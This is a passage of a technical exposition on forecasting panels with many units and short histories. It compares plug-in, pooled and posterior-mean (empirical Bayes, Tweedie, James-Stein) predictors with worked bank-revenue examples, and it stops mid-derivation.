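# Posterior-mean and plug-in predictors for panels with many units, and Tweedie's correction

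## Forecasting many units from few observations each

A panel is a data set that follows many units, such as banks, workers, cities or categories of consumer prices, over several periods. Panel forecasting uses these data to predict one variable for all the units at once. N is the number of units and T is the number of periods of data on each. In many panels, N is in the hundreds or thousands and T is below ten, so there is plenty of data overall but very little on any single unit.

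Bank revenue is a typical case. Stress tests under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 require US banks to estimate how their revenue would change in a bad economy, and a model used for this should at least forecast well in ordinary conditions. *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models* (Liu, Moon and Schorfheide, 2018) forecasts next quarter's revenue for panels of 613 to 920 bank holding companies, each with four to ten quarters of data. Longer histories are hard to use because mergers and new regulation after the financial crisis changed many of the companies.

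Four quarters of data are too few to estimate a bank's individual effect precisely. A forecaster can estimate each bank's effect from its own data and accept the noise, or treat all banks as alike and accept the error from ignoring their differences. The first approach is more common. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) observe in *Forecasting with panel data* that unit-specific and small multivariate models still dominate economic forecasting, partly because there is little guidance on which panel method works where. The posterior mean is a compromise between the two approaches. It starts from the bank's own estimate and adjusts it by an amount that depends on the distribution of all the banks' estimates. Tweedie's formula gives that amount directly from this distribution. It is named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, although the astronomer Arthur Eddington derived it earlier.

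### The basic model

Most of the theory uses the simplest model in which units differ:

Y_it = λ_i + ρY_i,t-1 + U_it, with U_it ~ N(0, σ²).

Y_it is the outcome of unit i in period t, such as a bank's revenue as a percentage of its assets. The persistence coefficient ρ is the fraction of last period's value that carries over into this one, and it is the same for every unit. U_it is the shock, the part of Y_it that nobody could have forecast. Shocks are independent across units and periods and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². These strong assumptions rule out, for instance, a recession that hits every bank in the same quarter, and they give a volatile bank the same σ² as a stable one.

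The remaining term, λ_i, is the unit effect, an intercept specific to unit i that is constant over time and not directly observed. When ρ lies between −1 and 1, unit i fluctuates around λ_i/(1 − ρ), so positive carry-over turns a small difference in λ_i into a larger difference in level. With ρ = 0.8, two banks whose intercepts differ by 0.1 fluctuate around levels half a point apart.

Richer models let more than the intercept vary across units. Song, Lee and Ng (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation in Heterogeneous Coefficient Panel Models*, model the earnings of American workers with a separate intercept, return to experience, persistence and shock variance for each worker. The intercept-only model already has the difficulty, though, and its algebra is shorter.

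A larger panel does not improve the estimates of all the parameters. Every unit carries information about ρ and σ², so a forecaster with a thousand banks can estimate both well even if T is only four. One way to estimate ρ is to subtract each period's equation from the next, which cancels λ_i, and then use an earlier value of Y as an instrument (a variable that correlates with the lagged change but not with the shocks in the equation). Adding units does not help in this way for λ_i, which enters only the T observations of unit i, and each additional bank adds another unknown intercept.

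In an earlier draft of the same paper, Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2017) remark that research on dynamic panels focused almost exclusively on the common parameters and treated the unit effects as a nuisance to remove. That works for estimating ρ, but a forecaster also needs each unit's intercept.

### The unit estimate and its noise

The natural estimate of λ_i from unit i's own data takes each observation, removes the part that carried over from the period before, and averages what is left:

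λ̂_i = (1/T) Σ_t (Y_it − ρY_i,t-1).

By the model, each term in the sum equals λ_i + U_it. The average is therefore

λ̂_i = λ_i + (U_i1 + … + U_iT)/T,

the true unit effect plus the average shock. The average of T independent shocks has mean zero and variance σ²/T, so λ̂_i is right on average, and its noise variance is s² = σ²/T. With normal shocks the noise is normal too. The value of ρ does not enter s².

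Suppose a bank has a true λ_i of 0, a ρ of 0.8 and a starting value of 1, and its next four shocks are 0.9, −0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. These shocks are unremarkable when σ² = 1. The series is then 1.70, 1.16, 1.63, 1.90. Subtracting 0.8 times the previous value from each observation recovers the shocks, and their average is the estimate, λ̂_i = 0.5. A forecaster can't detect this error from the bank's own data. The forecast for the fifth quarter is 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.90 = 2.02, whereas a forecaster who knew λ_i would predict 1.52.

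Errors of this kind vary with a unit's rank. Liu and colleagues point out that a run of very high outcomes produces a high estimate of λ_i, even though part of the run was luck. Banks at the top of a list of λ̂_i are there partly because they are good and partly because they had favorable shocks, so their estimates tend to be too high, while those at the bottom tend to be too low.

This calculation takes ρ as known. In practice the forecaster uses an estimate ρ̂, which adds a little error, but that error matters less as the panel widens. Summed over all N units, the squared error from using ρ̂ instead of ρ in the carry-over term stays bounded as N grows, while the squared noise in the λ̂_i grows in proportion to N. Only more periods per unit reduce the noise in each λ̂_i, and halving its standard deviation takes four times as many quarters.

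### Plug-in, pooled and posterior-mean predictors

If λ_i and ρ were known, the best forecast of Y_i,T+1 would be λ_i + ρY_iT, and the only error would be next period's shock. The three predictors differ in what they put in place of λ_i.

The plug-in predictor treats the unit estimate as if it were the truth:

Ŷ_i,T+1 = λ̂_i + ρ̂Y_iT.

The plug-in predictor passes all the noise in λ̂_i on to the forecast. The resulting increase in forecast error is easy to calculate and, in short panels, often large.

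The pooled predictor gives every unit the same intercept. The forecaster runs one least-squares regression over all N × T observations and uses the resulting pair of coefficients for everybody:

Ŷ_i,T+1 = λ̂_P + ρ̂_P Y_iT.

Noise is hardly an issue for the pooled regression, since it estimates only an intercept and ρ from thousands of observations. The problem is that it ignores real differences between units. A bank with a high λ_i has high revenue quarter after quarter, and a regression with a single intercept can account for that only through a higher ρ. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, the pooled regression produced an intercept near zero and a ρ near one, which amounts to forecasting no change. Those forecasts did quite well, so a model that is wrong about the units can still forecast well.

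The posterior-mean predictor replaces λ_i by its expected value, given the unit's data and the distribution of unit effects across the population:

Ŷ_i,T+1 = E[λ_i | Y_i0, …, Y_iT] + ρ̂Y_iT.

The expectation is a weighted average over the possible values of λ_i. The weight on each value λ is how common it is among the units, given by the population distribution π(λ), multiplied by how probable the observed λ̂_i would be if λ_i equaled λ. With normal shocks and known ρ and σ², λ̂_i contains all the information about λ_i in periods 1 to T, so the forecaster can use that one number in place of the whole series.

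A bank with a high λ_i has probably had high revenue for years, so it enters the sample with a high starting value Y_i0. Y_i0 therefore also carries information about λ_i, a situation econometricians call correlated random effects. Letting π depend on Y_i0 accounts for this, because the relevant population for each bank is then the banks with the same starting value.

The plug-in and pooled predictors are limiting cases of the posterior mean. If unit effects vary far more than the noise, the population distribution is almost flat near λ̂_i, and the posterior mean is close to λ̂_i. If unit effects cluster tightly around one value, the posterior mean is close to that value whatever λ̂_i is. Most real panels lie between these cases, and the forecaster does not know in advance where.

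### Compound risk, the oracle and regret

Comparing predictors requires a yardstick. For a single unit it is the squared forecast error, (Ŷ_i,T+1 − Y_i,T+1)², under which a miss of 2 counts four times as much as a miss of 1, and a forecast that is too high counts the same as one that is too low by the same amount. For the panel it is the compound risk, the expected value of the sum of these squared errors over all N units:

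R_N = E[ Σ_i (Ŷ_i,T+1 − Y_i,T+1)² ].

The expectation is over all the random quantities in the model, which are the histories, the unit effects and next period's shocks. Dividing by N gives the average per unit, which is often easier to read and ranks predictors in the same order.

Summing risk over units is a substantive choice. Song and colleagues contrast it with the separate approach, which treats each unit's parameter as a fixed number, considers the risk for that unit alone, and leads to the unit's own maximum-likelihood estimate (here λ̂_i). Under compound risk, a method may forecast some units worse than if it had used only their own data, provided that the gains elsewhere outweigh the losses. The units likely to lose are the truly exceptional ones, because the method moves their estimates towards those of typical units. Someone forecasting a thousand banks to judge the banking system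 should accept that tradeoff, but the manager of one exceptional bank might not.

No predictor can reach zero risk, because the shocks U_i,T+1 cannot be foreseen. The fair standard is the oracle predictor, which is the posterior mean computed from all the data when ρ, σ² and the population distribution π are known but the individual λ_i are not. Its compound risk is the sum of the risk from the remaining uncertainty about the λ_i and Nσ² from the future shocks.

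The regret of a predictor is its compound risk minus the oracle's. It measures the loss from estimating ρ, σ² and π, or from ignoring π. Most of the oracle's risk is usually Nσ², which no predictor can reduce, so a regret that is small relative to the total may still be large relative to the part that comes from not knowing the λ_i. Researchers therefore often report relative regret, which divides the regret by that part alone. If all units had the same intercept, the oracle would know it exactly and the divisor would be zero, so Liu and colleagues add a small constant to it, about 2 in their simulations with a thousand units.

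### The prior as a fact about the population

The prior π is the distribution of λ_i across the units in the panel, such as how many banks have an intercept near 0 and how many near 1. It is not an opinion the analyst held before looking at the data, as the Bayesian term might suggest. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020, *Econometrica*) define it as a prior that "equals the population distribution" of the coefficients. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, calls such a distribution an objective description of how parameters vary. For example, the share of schools that raise test scores by more than a given amount is a fact about schools, even if no one has measured it.

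Computing posterior means with a prior estimated from the cross-section is called empirical Bayes, and it began with the statistician Herbert Robbins in the 1950s. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, retell his first example. Each of many parameters equals either −1 or 1, and the statistician observes each one once, with normal noise of variance 1. From one observation alone, the sensible guess is its sign, which is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. But if most of the observations are positive, most of the parameters are probably 1. The statistician needs no prior opinion about the fraction p of parameters that equal 1, because the average observation ȳ gives an estimate of it, (ȳ + 1)/2. If that estimate is three quarters, the better rule is to guess 1 whenever the observation exceeds −0.549, which cuts the error rate by about a fifth.

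For unit effects the same idea works through variances. Since λ̂_i is λ_i plus independent noise, the variance of the estimates across units is the variance V of the unit effects plus the noise variance s². Hence

V = Var(λ̂_i) − s²,

and the average of the λ̂_i estimates the population mean μ. Walters gives the general recipe in three steps: estimate every unit's parameter and its standard error, recover the distribution of the true parameters from the noisy estimates, and then use that distribution to revise each estimate.

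The λ_i can be treated as random draws even when they are fixed numbers and the panel includes every bank. Walters concedes that random sampling is a poor description of cases such as the schools of one city, where it makes little sense to ask about schools that a sampler missed. He argues that the resulting estimates still do better on average, even if the λ_i were not drawn at random. Koenker and Gu do not need the random-draw assumption, because for a rule that treats every unit's data alike, the average loss over a fixed list of parameters equals the expected loss when the histogram of that list is the prior.

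The argument does require a sensible choice of units to pool. Robbins once wrote that his observations might concern a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star, a remark that Koenker and Gu find a bit disingenuous. One could draw a histogram of such a collection, but it would hardly improve the estimate for any one of them.

### A running example

The calculations use N = 1,000 units with T = 4 observations each. The shocks have variance σ² = 1, so the noise in the unit estimate has variance s² = 1/4 = 0.25 and standard deviation 0.5. The unit effects are normally distributed with population mean μ = 0 and variance V, which is either 1 or 0.1, and they are unrelated to the starting values. The sizes follow the first simulation of Liu and colleagues, who set ρ = 0.8 and draw the λ_i from a skewed gamma distribution. A normal distribution is simpler for hand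 calculation.

When V = 1, the estimates λ̂_i have a variance of 1.25 across units, and a fifth of it is noise. When V = 0.1, their variance is 0.35, and more than two thirds of it is noise. A forecaster who saw only the estimates and knew that s² = 0.25 could easily tell these two populations apart. With N = 1,000 normal draws, the standard error of the estimated V is √(2/N) × (V + s²), which is about 0.06 in the first population and 0.016 in the second. The forecaster can therefore estimate how much the units differ fairly precisely, even though each λ̂_i has a standard error of 0.5.

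## How noisy unit estimates inflate the plug-in forecast error

The cost of the noise is easiest to calculate when the forecaster already knows ρ, σ², μ and V, and the unit effects follow a normal distribution. Only the individual λ_i are then unknown. Every one-step forecast has the form ℓ_i + ρY_iT, where ℓ_i is whatever number the forecaster uses in place of λ_i. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome, λ_i + ρY_iT + U_i,T+1, cancels the carry-over term:

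Y_i,T+1 − Ŷ_i,T+1 = U_i,T+1 + (λ_i − ℓ_i).

Next period's shock is independent of everything that has happened so far, so the expected squared error is σ² + E[(λ_i − ℓ_i)²]. The predictors differ only in the second term.

### The risk of each predictor

The plug-in predictor uses ℓ_i = λ̂_i, which differs from λ_i by the average of the T past shocks. That average has variance s², so the risk per unit is

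σ² + s² = σ²(1 + 1/T).

With four quarters of data this is 25 per cent above σ². With a single observation it is 2σ², twice the minimum. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro, 2023) compares forecasts in this single-observation case. V does not appear in the formula, so the plug-in forecast is equally accurate whether the banks are nearly identical or very different. Pesaran and colleagues prove the same for unit-by-unit forecasts with other regressors.

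The pooled predictor, in this simplified setting, uses ℓ_i = μ and the true ρ. Its error in the intercept is λ_i − μ, which has variance V, so its risk is

σ² + V.

T does not appear in this formula, so more quarters of data do not reduce the extra error from giving every bank the same intercept. Pesaran and colleagues show that this extra error remains even when N and T both grow without limit. A pooled regression with its own, higher ρ̂_P can have a smaller error than the formula gives.

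The plug-in forecast is better than the pooled forecast when V is larger than s² and worse when V is smaller. In the one-observation case of Giacomini and colleagues, s² equals σ², so the two forecasts are equally accurate when the unit effects have the same variance as the shocks.

For the posterior mean, the weight on each possible value λ is proportional to

exp{−(λ − μ)²/2V} × exp{−(λ̂_i − λ)²/2s²}.

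The exponent is quadratic in λ, so the posterior distribution is normal and its mean is at the peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (λ − μ)/V = (λ̂_i − λ)/s², and solving for λ gives the linear shrinkage rule:

E[λ_i | λ̂_i] = λ̂_i − [s²/(V + s²)](λ̂_i − μ).

The rule moves each estimate towards the population mean by a fixed fraction of its distance from that mean. The fraction, s²/(V + s²), is the share of noise in the variance of the estimates, which in the running example is 0.2 when V = 1 and 0.71 when V = 0.1. The curvature of the exponent, 1/V + 1/s², is the inverse of the posterior variance, so the uncertainty that remains about λ_i is Vs²/(V + s²). The risk of the posterior-mean predictor is therefore

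σ² + Vs²/(V + s²).

The extra term is always smaller than both V and s². Giacomini and colleagues obtain the same weight without assuming normality, using only the means and variances to find the best rule that is linear in the unit's average. With a non-normal prior, the linear rule still has this risk, but a nonlinear rule may do better.

With σ² = 1 and T = 4, the risks per unit are:

| Variance of unit effects | Plug-in | Pooled | Posterior mean |
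|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| V = 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| V = 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.071 |
| V = 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plug-in predictor's expected squared error exceeds the posterior mean's by s² − Vs²/(V + s²) = s⁴/(V + s²). Dividing this excess by the Vs²/(V + s²) term in the oracle's risk gives a relative regret of s²/V. With s² = 0.25, the relative regret is 0.25 when V = 1 and 2.5 when V = 0.1. Across 1,000 banks, the plug-in predictor adds 50 units of squared error when V = 1 and 179 when V = 0.1. The simulated relative regrets of Liu and colleagues are somewhat higher, at 0.42 and 2.73, because their unit effects are skewed and their oracle accounts for the skew. The same steps for the pooled predictor give an excess of V²/(V + s²) and a relative regret of V/s².

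If a forecaster guesses wrong about V, the plug-in predictor's excess error is at most s², however similar the units are, whereas the pooled predictor's grows without limit as the units become more different. This is a reasonable argument for forecasting each unit separately when nothing is known about V, though forecasters rarely know nothing about V in a wide panel.

The table also shows that the posterior mean sometimes gains little over the better of the two simple methods. The gain is largest, at s²/2, when V = s² and the simple methods tie. That is 1/(2(T + 1)) of the simple methods' risk, or 10 per cent with four observations per unit and 25 per cent with one. Much of the posterior mean's practical value is that the forecaster does not have to choose between the simple methods, since the wrong choice can raise the risk by far more than 10 per cent.

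These percentages include σ², which no method can remove. The improvement is larger for the unit effects, since the posterior mean's squared error is the fraction V/(V + s²) of the plug-in's. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, applied shrinkage rules to three problems, including predicting the batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 at-bats. In each problem the shrinkage rules had less than half the mean squared error of the sample means. The fraction in the formula is below one half when V is smaller than s², which for the baseball players means that their abilities vary less than the sampling error in their averages.

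### Why the highest and lowest forecasts are biased

The unit estimate is unbiased, but the highest estimates still tend to be too high and the lowest too low. Unbiased means that if the same four quarters could be repeated many times for one bank, with new shocks each time, the average of its estimates would equal its true λ_i. The forecaster has only one estimate for each bank and needs to know the average λ_i among banks with that same estimate.

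In the population with V = 1, a bank with an estimate of λ̂ = 2 might have a true λ of 1.5 and shocks that averaged +0.5, or a true λ of 2.5 and shocks that averaged −0.5. The two shock averages are equally likely, but under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a λ near 1.5 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as common as one near 2.5. So among the banks at λ̂ = 2, those whose shocks averaged +0.5 outnumber those whose shocks averaged −0.5 by about seven to one. Positive shock averages of any other size also outnumber negative ones of the same size, so the average λ_i of these banks is below 2, which is regression to the mean.

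When V = 1, the shrinkage rule gives a bank with an estimate of 2 a posterior mean of 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. Noise has therefore raised such estimates by 0.4 on average, and the plug-in forecast is too high by the same amount. Its expected squared error is 1.20 + 0.4² = 1.36, compared with 1.20 for the posterior mean.

When V = 0.1, the posterior mean is 2 − 0.714 × 2 = 0.57. An estimate of 2 is then mostly luck, and the plug-in forecast is too high by 1.43 on average. Its expected squared error is 3.11, compared with 1.07 for the posterior mean. Each bank in this population has about a one in 2,800 chance of an estimate above 2, compared with about 37 in 1,000 when V = 1.

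A larger group shows the same bias. When V = 1, the fifty highest of a thousand estimates average about 2.31, but the true effects of those fifty banks average 1.84. When V = 0.1, the estimates average 1.22 and the true effects 0.35. The plug-in forecasts for these banks a quarter later would be too high on average by 0.46 and 0.87, respectively. The forecasts for the fifty lowest would be too low by the same amounts, and the errors would cancel over the whole panel.

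Geneticists face this problem, which they call the winner's curse, when they pick the strongest associations from a very large number of genetic variants. *SumVg*, a method for estimating heritability from such studies, uses Tweedie's formula to correct for it.

In the basic model, this bias accounts for all of the plug-in's excess risk. At a given estimate the bias is [s²/(V + s²)](λ̂_i − μ). The variance of the estimates is V + s², so the average of the squared bias over all units is

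[s²/(V + s²)]² × (V + s²) = s⁴/(V + s²),

which is exactly the plug-in's excess over the posterior mean. A unit with an estimate at the population mean loses nothing from the plug-in method, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the mean.

Stigler (1990), in *The 1988 Neyman Memorial Lecture*, uses two regression lines to explain the point. The regression of λ̂_i on λ_i has slope 1 because the estimates are unbiased, and the plug-in method uses this line in reverse to predict λ_i from λ̂_i. A forecaster who starts from λ̂_i needs the regression of λ_i on λ̂_i, whose slope is V/(V + s²). Francis Galton knew in the 1880s that two such lines can differ a great deal. By 1923 the psychologist Truman Kelley was using the second kind of line to shrink pupils' test scores towards the average, which gave better estimates of their true scores.

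Stigler shows that there is a least-squares line of λ_i on λ̂_i even when the true effects λ_i are fixed. The forecaster cannot compute this line because the λ_i are unobserved, but can estimate its slope as one minus the ratio of the noise variance to the observed variance of the λ̂_i. With only one or two units, the line passes through the points, so regression gives no reason to move the estimates.

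Correcting the bias for units with a high estimate creates one for units with a high true effect. When V = 1, a bank whose λ_i really is 2 has an average estimate of 2 and an average posterior mean of 1.6. For a unit with a given λ_i, the squared error of the shrunken estimate is larger than s² whenever

(λ_i − μ)² > 2V + s².

With V = 1 this means a true effect more than 1.5 away from the mean, which holds for 13 per cent of the units. With V = 0.1 it holds for 3 per cent. The plug-in forecast is better for these units, but nobody can pick them out by their estimates alone, because many banks with equally high estimates were only lucky.

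Giacomini and colleagues call this problem the "tyranny of the majority". They consider it serious when a decision affects one person or institution, such as dismissing a teacher or rewarding a hospital. Their alternative calculates each unit's weight from that unit's own history. This avoids treating all the other units as equally relevant, but a few observations give only a rough estimate of the weight a unit should get.

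### More periods per unit

A longer panel reduces s² = σ²/T, so the plug-in predictor's risk falls from 1.25 with four periods to 1.05 with 20 and 1.01 with 100. The pooled predictor's risk stays at 2.00 in one population and 1.10 in the other, where V = 0.1. There, pooling is better until T reaches 10, where s² equals V and the two risks are equal, and the plug-in predictor is better after that.

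The gap in risk between the plug-in and the posterior mean, s⁴/(V + s²), shrinks faster than the noise variance s² as the panel gets longer. When s² is well below V, the gap is close to σ⁴/(T²V), so doubling the panel's length divides it by about four. The next table gives the gap as a percentage of the posterior mean's risk.

| Periods | V = 1 | V = 0.1 | V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4 | 4.2 | 16.7 | 25 |
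| T = 20 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5 |
| T = 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 |

The plug-in method is good enough when s²/V is small. If a forecaster accepts a risk 1 per cent above the best possible, ten periods are enough when V = 1, but 27 are needed when V = 0.1 and 100 when the units are identical. Before choosing a method, a forecaster can compare the variance of the λ̂_i across units with s². If the variance is many times s², shrinkage will improve the forecasts little. This check is less reliable in a small panel. With a dozen units instead of a thousand, the standard error of the estimated V in the first population would be about 0.5, half of V.

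The long panels in the table are often unusable even where the records exist, as with the banks after the financial crisis. Giacomini and colleagues mention that macroeconomic forecasters also use short estimation windows because parameters change. In such cases T is small by choice, and the unit estimates are noisy as a result.

### More coefficients per unit

The inflation is worse when units differ in more than their intercepts. Suppose each bank also has its own response to the unemployment rate. Then λ_i is a vector of coefficients, and w_t holds the regressors for period t, here the constant 1 and the unemployment rate. The forecaster obtains λ̂_i by regressing Y_it − ρY_i,t-1 on w_t with bank i's own data. Writing w for the regressors in the forecast period, the plug-in forecast error is

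U_i,T+1 − w′(λ̂_i − λ_i),

and the risk is σ² + w′Var(λ̂_i)w. With an intercept alone, w = 1 and the second term is s² again. For an intercept and one regressor x that the shocks do not affect, Pesaran and colleagues give a formula for it:

w′Var(λ̂_i)w = (σ²/T)[1 + (x_T+1 − x̄)²/S_x²],

where x̄ is the average of x over the T past periods and S_x² is its average squared deviation from x̄. The 1 in the brackets is the noise in the bank's level at average unemployment. The other part is the noise in its slope, and it grows with the square of the distance between next period's x and the values on which the slope was estimated.

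Suppose the unemployment rate was 4, 5, 6 and 7 per cent in the four quarters, so that x̄ = 5.5 and S_x² = 1.25, and let σ² = 1 as before. If unemployment next quarter is 5.5 per cent, estimation error adds 0.25 to the risk, the same as with an intercept alone. If unemployment rises to 8 per cent, estimation error adds 0.25 × (1 + 6.25/1.25) = 1.5 and the risk is 2.5. In a stress scenario with 10 per cent unemployment, it adds 4.3 and the risk is 5.3. All the banks face the same unemployment rate, so the risk rises for every forecast in the panel at once.

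The amount a forecaster loses by ignoring the other banks depends on how much the banks' coefficients differ. Suppose the banks' levels at 5.5 per cent unemployment have variance 1 and their slopes, independently, have variance 0.1. The slope estimate has noise variance 1/5 = 0.2. Because x is measured from its average, the errors in level and slope are uncorrelated, so the shrinkage rule applies to each separately. It moves the level estimate a fifth of the way to its mean and the slope estimate two thirds of the way. At 8 per cent unemployment the posterior-mean predictor has a risk of 1.62, against 2.50 for the plug-in and 2.63 for the pooled predictor. At 5.5 per cent the three risks are 1.20, 1.25 and 2.00, the same as in the model with only an intercept.

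The accuracy of real forecasts depends on the regressors in a similar way. In a panel of house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, Pesaran and colleagues found that pooled forecasts had a mean squared error 8 per cent lower than unit-by-unit forecasts. But unit-by-unit forecasts were more accurate when the regressors in the forecast period were close to their sample averages, which is where the formula implies that estimating each unit separately adds the least error.

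The number of periods matters most when it is close to the number of coefficients. When a regressor rises by one unit every period, as unemployment does in the example, the inflation is σ²(4T + 2)/(T(T − 1)). With T = 20 this is 0.22σ², about four times the 0.05σ² for an intercept alone. It rises to 1.5σ² with T = 4 and 5σ² with T = 2, where the forecaster is extending a straight line through two noisy points.

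For regressors that are independent normal draws, in the past periods and the forecast period alike, the average inflation with an intercept and p such regressors is

σ²[1/T + (1 + 1/T) × p/(T − p − 2)].

The inflation grows rapidly because of the term T − p − 2 in the denominator. With ten periods and σ² = 1, it is 0.10 for an intercept alone, 0.26 for two coefficients, 0.76 for four, 1.93 for six and 7.8 for eight. For nine coefficients it is infinite, although the regression still has one more observation than it has coefficients. In a sample this short, the past values of the regressors sometimes hardly vary in some direction, and the estimates can then be very far from the true coefficients.

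This is a realistic range for bank panels. Liu and colleagues allow a bank's revenue to depend on the unemployment rate, an interest rate and an interest rate spread, with responses that differ between banks. With the intercept, that can mean estimating four coefficients for each bank from at most ten quarters of data. They note that the gain from a prior is generally larger when T is smaller relative to the number of unit-specific coefficients.

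When the persistence coefficient is unit-specific, its least-squares estimate in a short sample is biased as well as noisy, because the regressor is the lagged outcome, which contains past shocks. Song and colleagues found such estimates unreliable when they fitted four parameters to each of 938 workers' earnings. A substantial fraction of the individual persistence estimates were negative, whereas the posterior means were mostly positive and lay much closer to their average of 0.42. Across workers, the variance of the posterior means was 48 per cent lower than that of the individual estimates for persistence, 63 per cent lower for the intercept and 72 per cent lower for the return to experience.

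Some reduction of this kind is built into the method and does not by itself prove that the individual estimates were wrong. In the basic model with V = 1, the λ̂_i have variance 1.25 and the posterior means have variance 0.8, so the λ̂_i are more spread out than the true λ_i and the posterior means are less spread out. Forecast accuracy is a better test. When Song and colleagues held out each worker's last year of earnings and predicted it, the posterior means reduced the variance of the prediction errors by about a fifth.

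## Why the posterior mean minimises the average forecast error

The risk calculations so far assumed that unit effects are normally distributed, but the posterior mean has the lowest compound risk under any population distribution. The proof is for the oracle forecaster and assumes that the units are independent draws from one population, so every pair (λ_i, Y_i0) comes from the same π.

### The argument for any prior

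At time T the forecaster knows the histories of all N banks, written 𝒴. The average in the compound risk can be taken in two stages, first over the unknown λ_i and U_i,T+1 with the histories held fixed, and then over the histories:

R_N = E{ Σ_i E[(Ŷ_i,T+1 − Y_i,T+1)² | 𝒴] }.

A forecast can be a different number for each possible set of histories, so the forecaster can minimize the whole expression by minimizing the inner sum for each set. Each forecast appears only in its own bank's term, so the forecaster can choose the N numbers one at a time.

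For one bank, let m_i = E[Y_i,T+1 | 𝒴]. Adding and subtracting m_i inside the square gives

E[(Ŷ_i,T+1 − Y_i,T+1)² | 𝒴] = (Ŷ_i,T+1 − m_i)² + Var(Y_i,T+1 | 𝒴).

The cross term is zero because Y_i,T+1 − m_i has mean zero given the histories. The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the squared distance is zero when the forecast equals m_i. Next period's shock has mean zero whatever the histories, so

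m_i = E[λ_i | 𝒴] + ρY_iT,

which is the posterior-mean predictor. Because the units are independent and the oracle already knows π, the other banks' histories say nothing more about λ_i, and the expectation depends on bank i's history alone.

Since all the banks come from the same π, the compound risk of a rule that treats them alike is N times the risk of a single forecast, averaged over π. Statisticians call this average the integrated risk or Bayes risk. Among such rules, the one that minimises the total risk for a thousand banks therefore also minimises the risk for one randomly drawn bank.

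With the distance at zero, only the variance is left. The oracle's risk is therefore

R_N^opt = E{ Σ_i [Var(λ_i | 𝒴_i) + σ²] },

where 𝒴_i is bank i's own history. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues use 1,000 units, three periods, and normal unit effects and shocks that both have variance 1. The posterior variance is then 0.25, so the formula gives a risk of 1,250, and their simulated oracle had 1,252.7.

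Any other forecast adds its squared distance from m_i. For example, a common way to remove λ_i is to forecast the change in Y from the previous change, which gives Ŷ_i,T+1 = Y_iT + ρ(Y_iT − Y_i,T-1). This equals (Y_iT − ρY_i,T-1) + ρY_iT, so it is a plug-in forecast that estimates λ_i from the last period alone. Its risk is 2σ², so its relative regret in the same simulation should be (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3. Liu and colleagues found 2.96.

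The proof holds even when the posterior mean is nonlinear in λ̂_i or lies further from the population mean than λ̂_i does. Suppose half the banks have λ_i = 1 and half have λ_i = −1, so that μ = 0 and V = 1, and s² = 0.25. The posterior mean is then tanh(λ̂_i/s²). For a bank with an estimate of 0.5 it is 0.96, which is further from the population mean than the estimate, whereas the linear shrinkage rule gives 0.40. With σ² = 1, the risk per unit is 1.07 for the posterior mean, 1.20 for the linear rule and 1.25 for the plug-in.

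### Choosing units by their data

A supervisor may care only about some of the banks, such as the 5 per cent with the highest latest revenue. These banks were probably lucky, but Liu and colleagues prove in their 2017 draft that selecting them requires no further correction. They multiply each unit's loss by an indicator D_i, which equals 1 for selected units and 0 for the rest, and which can be any function of all the units' histories. Once the histories are fixed, D_i is a known 0 or 1 that multiplies bank i's term in the inner sum, so the posterior mean still minimises that term.

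The posterior mean allows for luck. When V = 1, a bank with an estimate of 2 has a posterior mean of 1.6 whether or not anybody has singled it out. Liu and colleagues checked this in the three-period simulation with a persistence of 0.5. They grouped units by whether the latest outcome fell in the top, middle or bottom 5 per cent of the population distribution. In the top group, the plug-in forecasts were too high by a median of 0.56, and their relative regret was 1.42, compared with 0.05 in the middle group. The posterior-mean forecasts, with estimated parameters, had a median error of almost zero in the top group and a relative regret of 0.02.

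Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior already conditions on the data, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity to estimate before or after seeing them. But the forecaster has to condition on all the relevant data. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference*, study ten treatments whose true effects share a common component. In their example, the best observed result is 3.25. The posterior mean of that treatment's effect is 0.65 given that number alone, but 0.40 given also that the other nine results were lower. A result of 3.25 alone is evidence that the common component is high, and the lower results of the others weaken that evidence. In the basic panel model the common component is the population mean μ, which a forecaster with a thousand banks knows almost exactly.

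*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an exception that Mandel and Rinott found. In their example, an analyst sees an experiment only if it produced at least two successes. The posterior needs adjustment if all the experiments share one success probability, but not if each experiment has its own, drawn afresh from the prior. A panel of banks resembles the second case, because each bank has its own λ_i and contributes one history.

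### James and Stein's result for fixed unit effects

The proof used the assumption that the λ_i are random draws. In 1956 Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can lower the total error even when they are fixed numbers and nobody makes any assumption about their distribution. He and his student Willard James published a simple formula in 1961. For N unit estimates with independent normal noise of known variance s², it is

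λ̃_i = [1 − (N − 2)s²/S] λ̂_i, where S = Σ_j λ̂_j².

If N is at least 3, the λ̃_i have a smaller expected total squared error than the λ̂_i, whatever the true effects are.

Suppose three banks have true effects of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, the noise variance is 0.25, and the estimates are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.9. The sum of the squared estimates is S = 2.41, so the multiplier is 1 − 0.25/2.41 = 0.90 and the shrunken estimates are 1.08, −0.36 and 0.81. The total squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.12, although the second bank's estimate gets worse. Over repeated samples with the same true effects, the expected total falls from 0.75 to 0.70. If all the true effects were 0, it would fall from 0.75 to 0.50.

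Shrinkage works here because noise makes the estimates too spread out. The expected value of S is Σλ_i² + Ns², which is always larger than Σλ_i². If the forecaster multiplies every estimate by a constant c, the expected total squared error is

(1 − c)²Σλ_i² + c²Ns².

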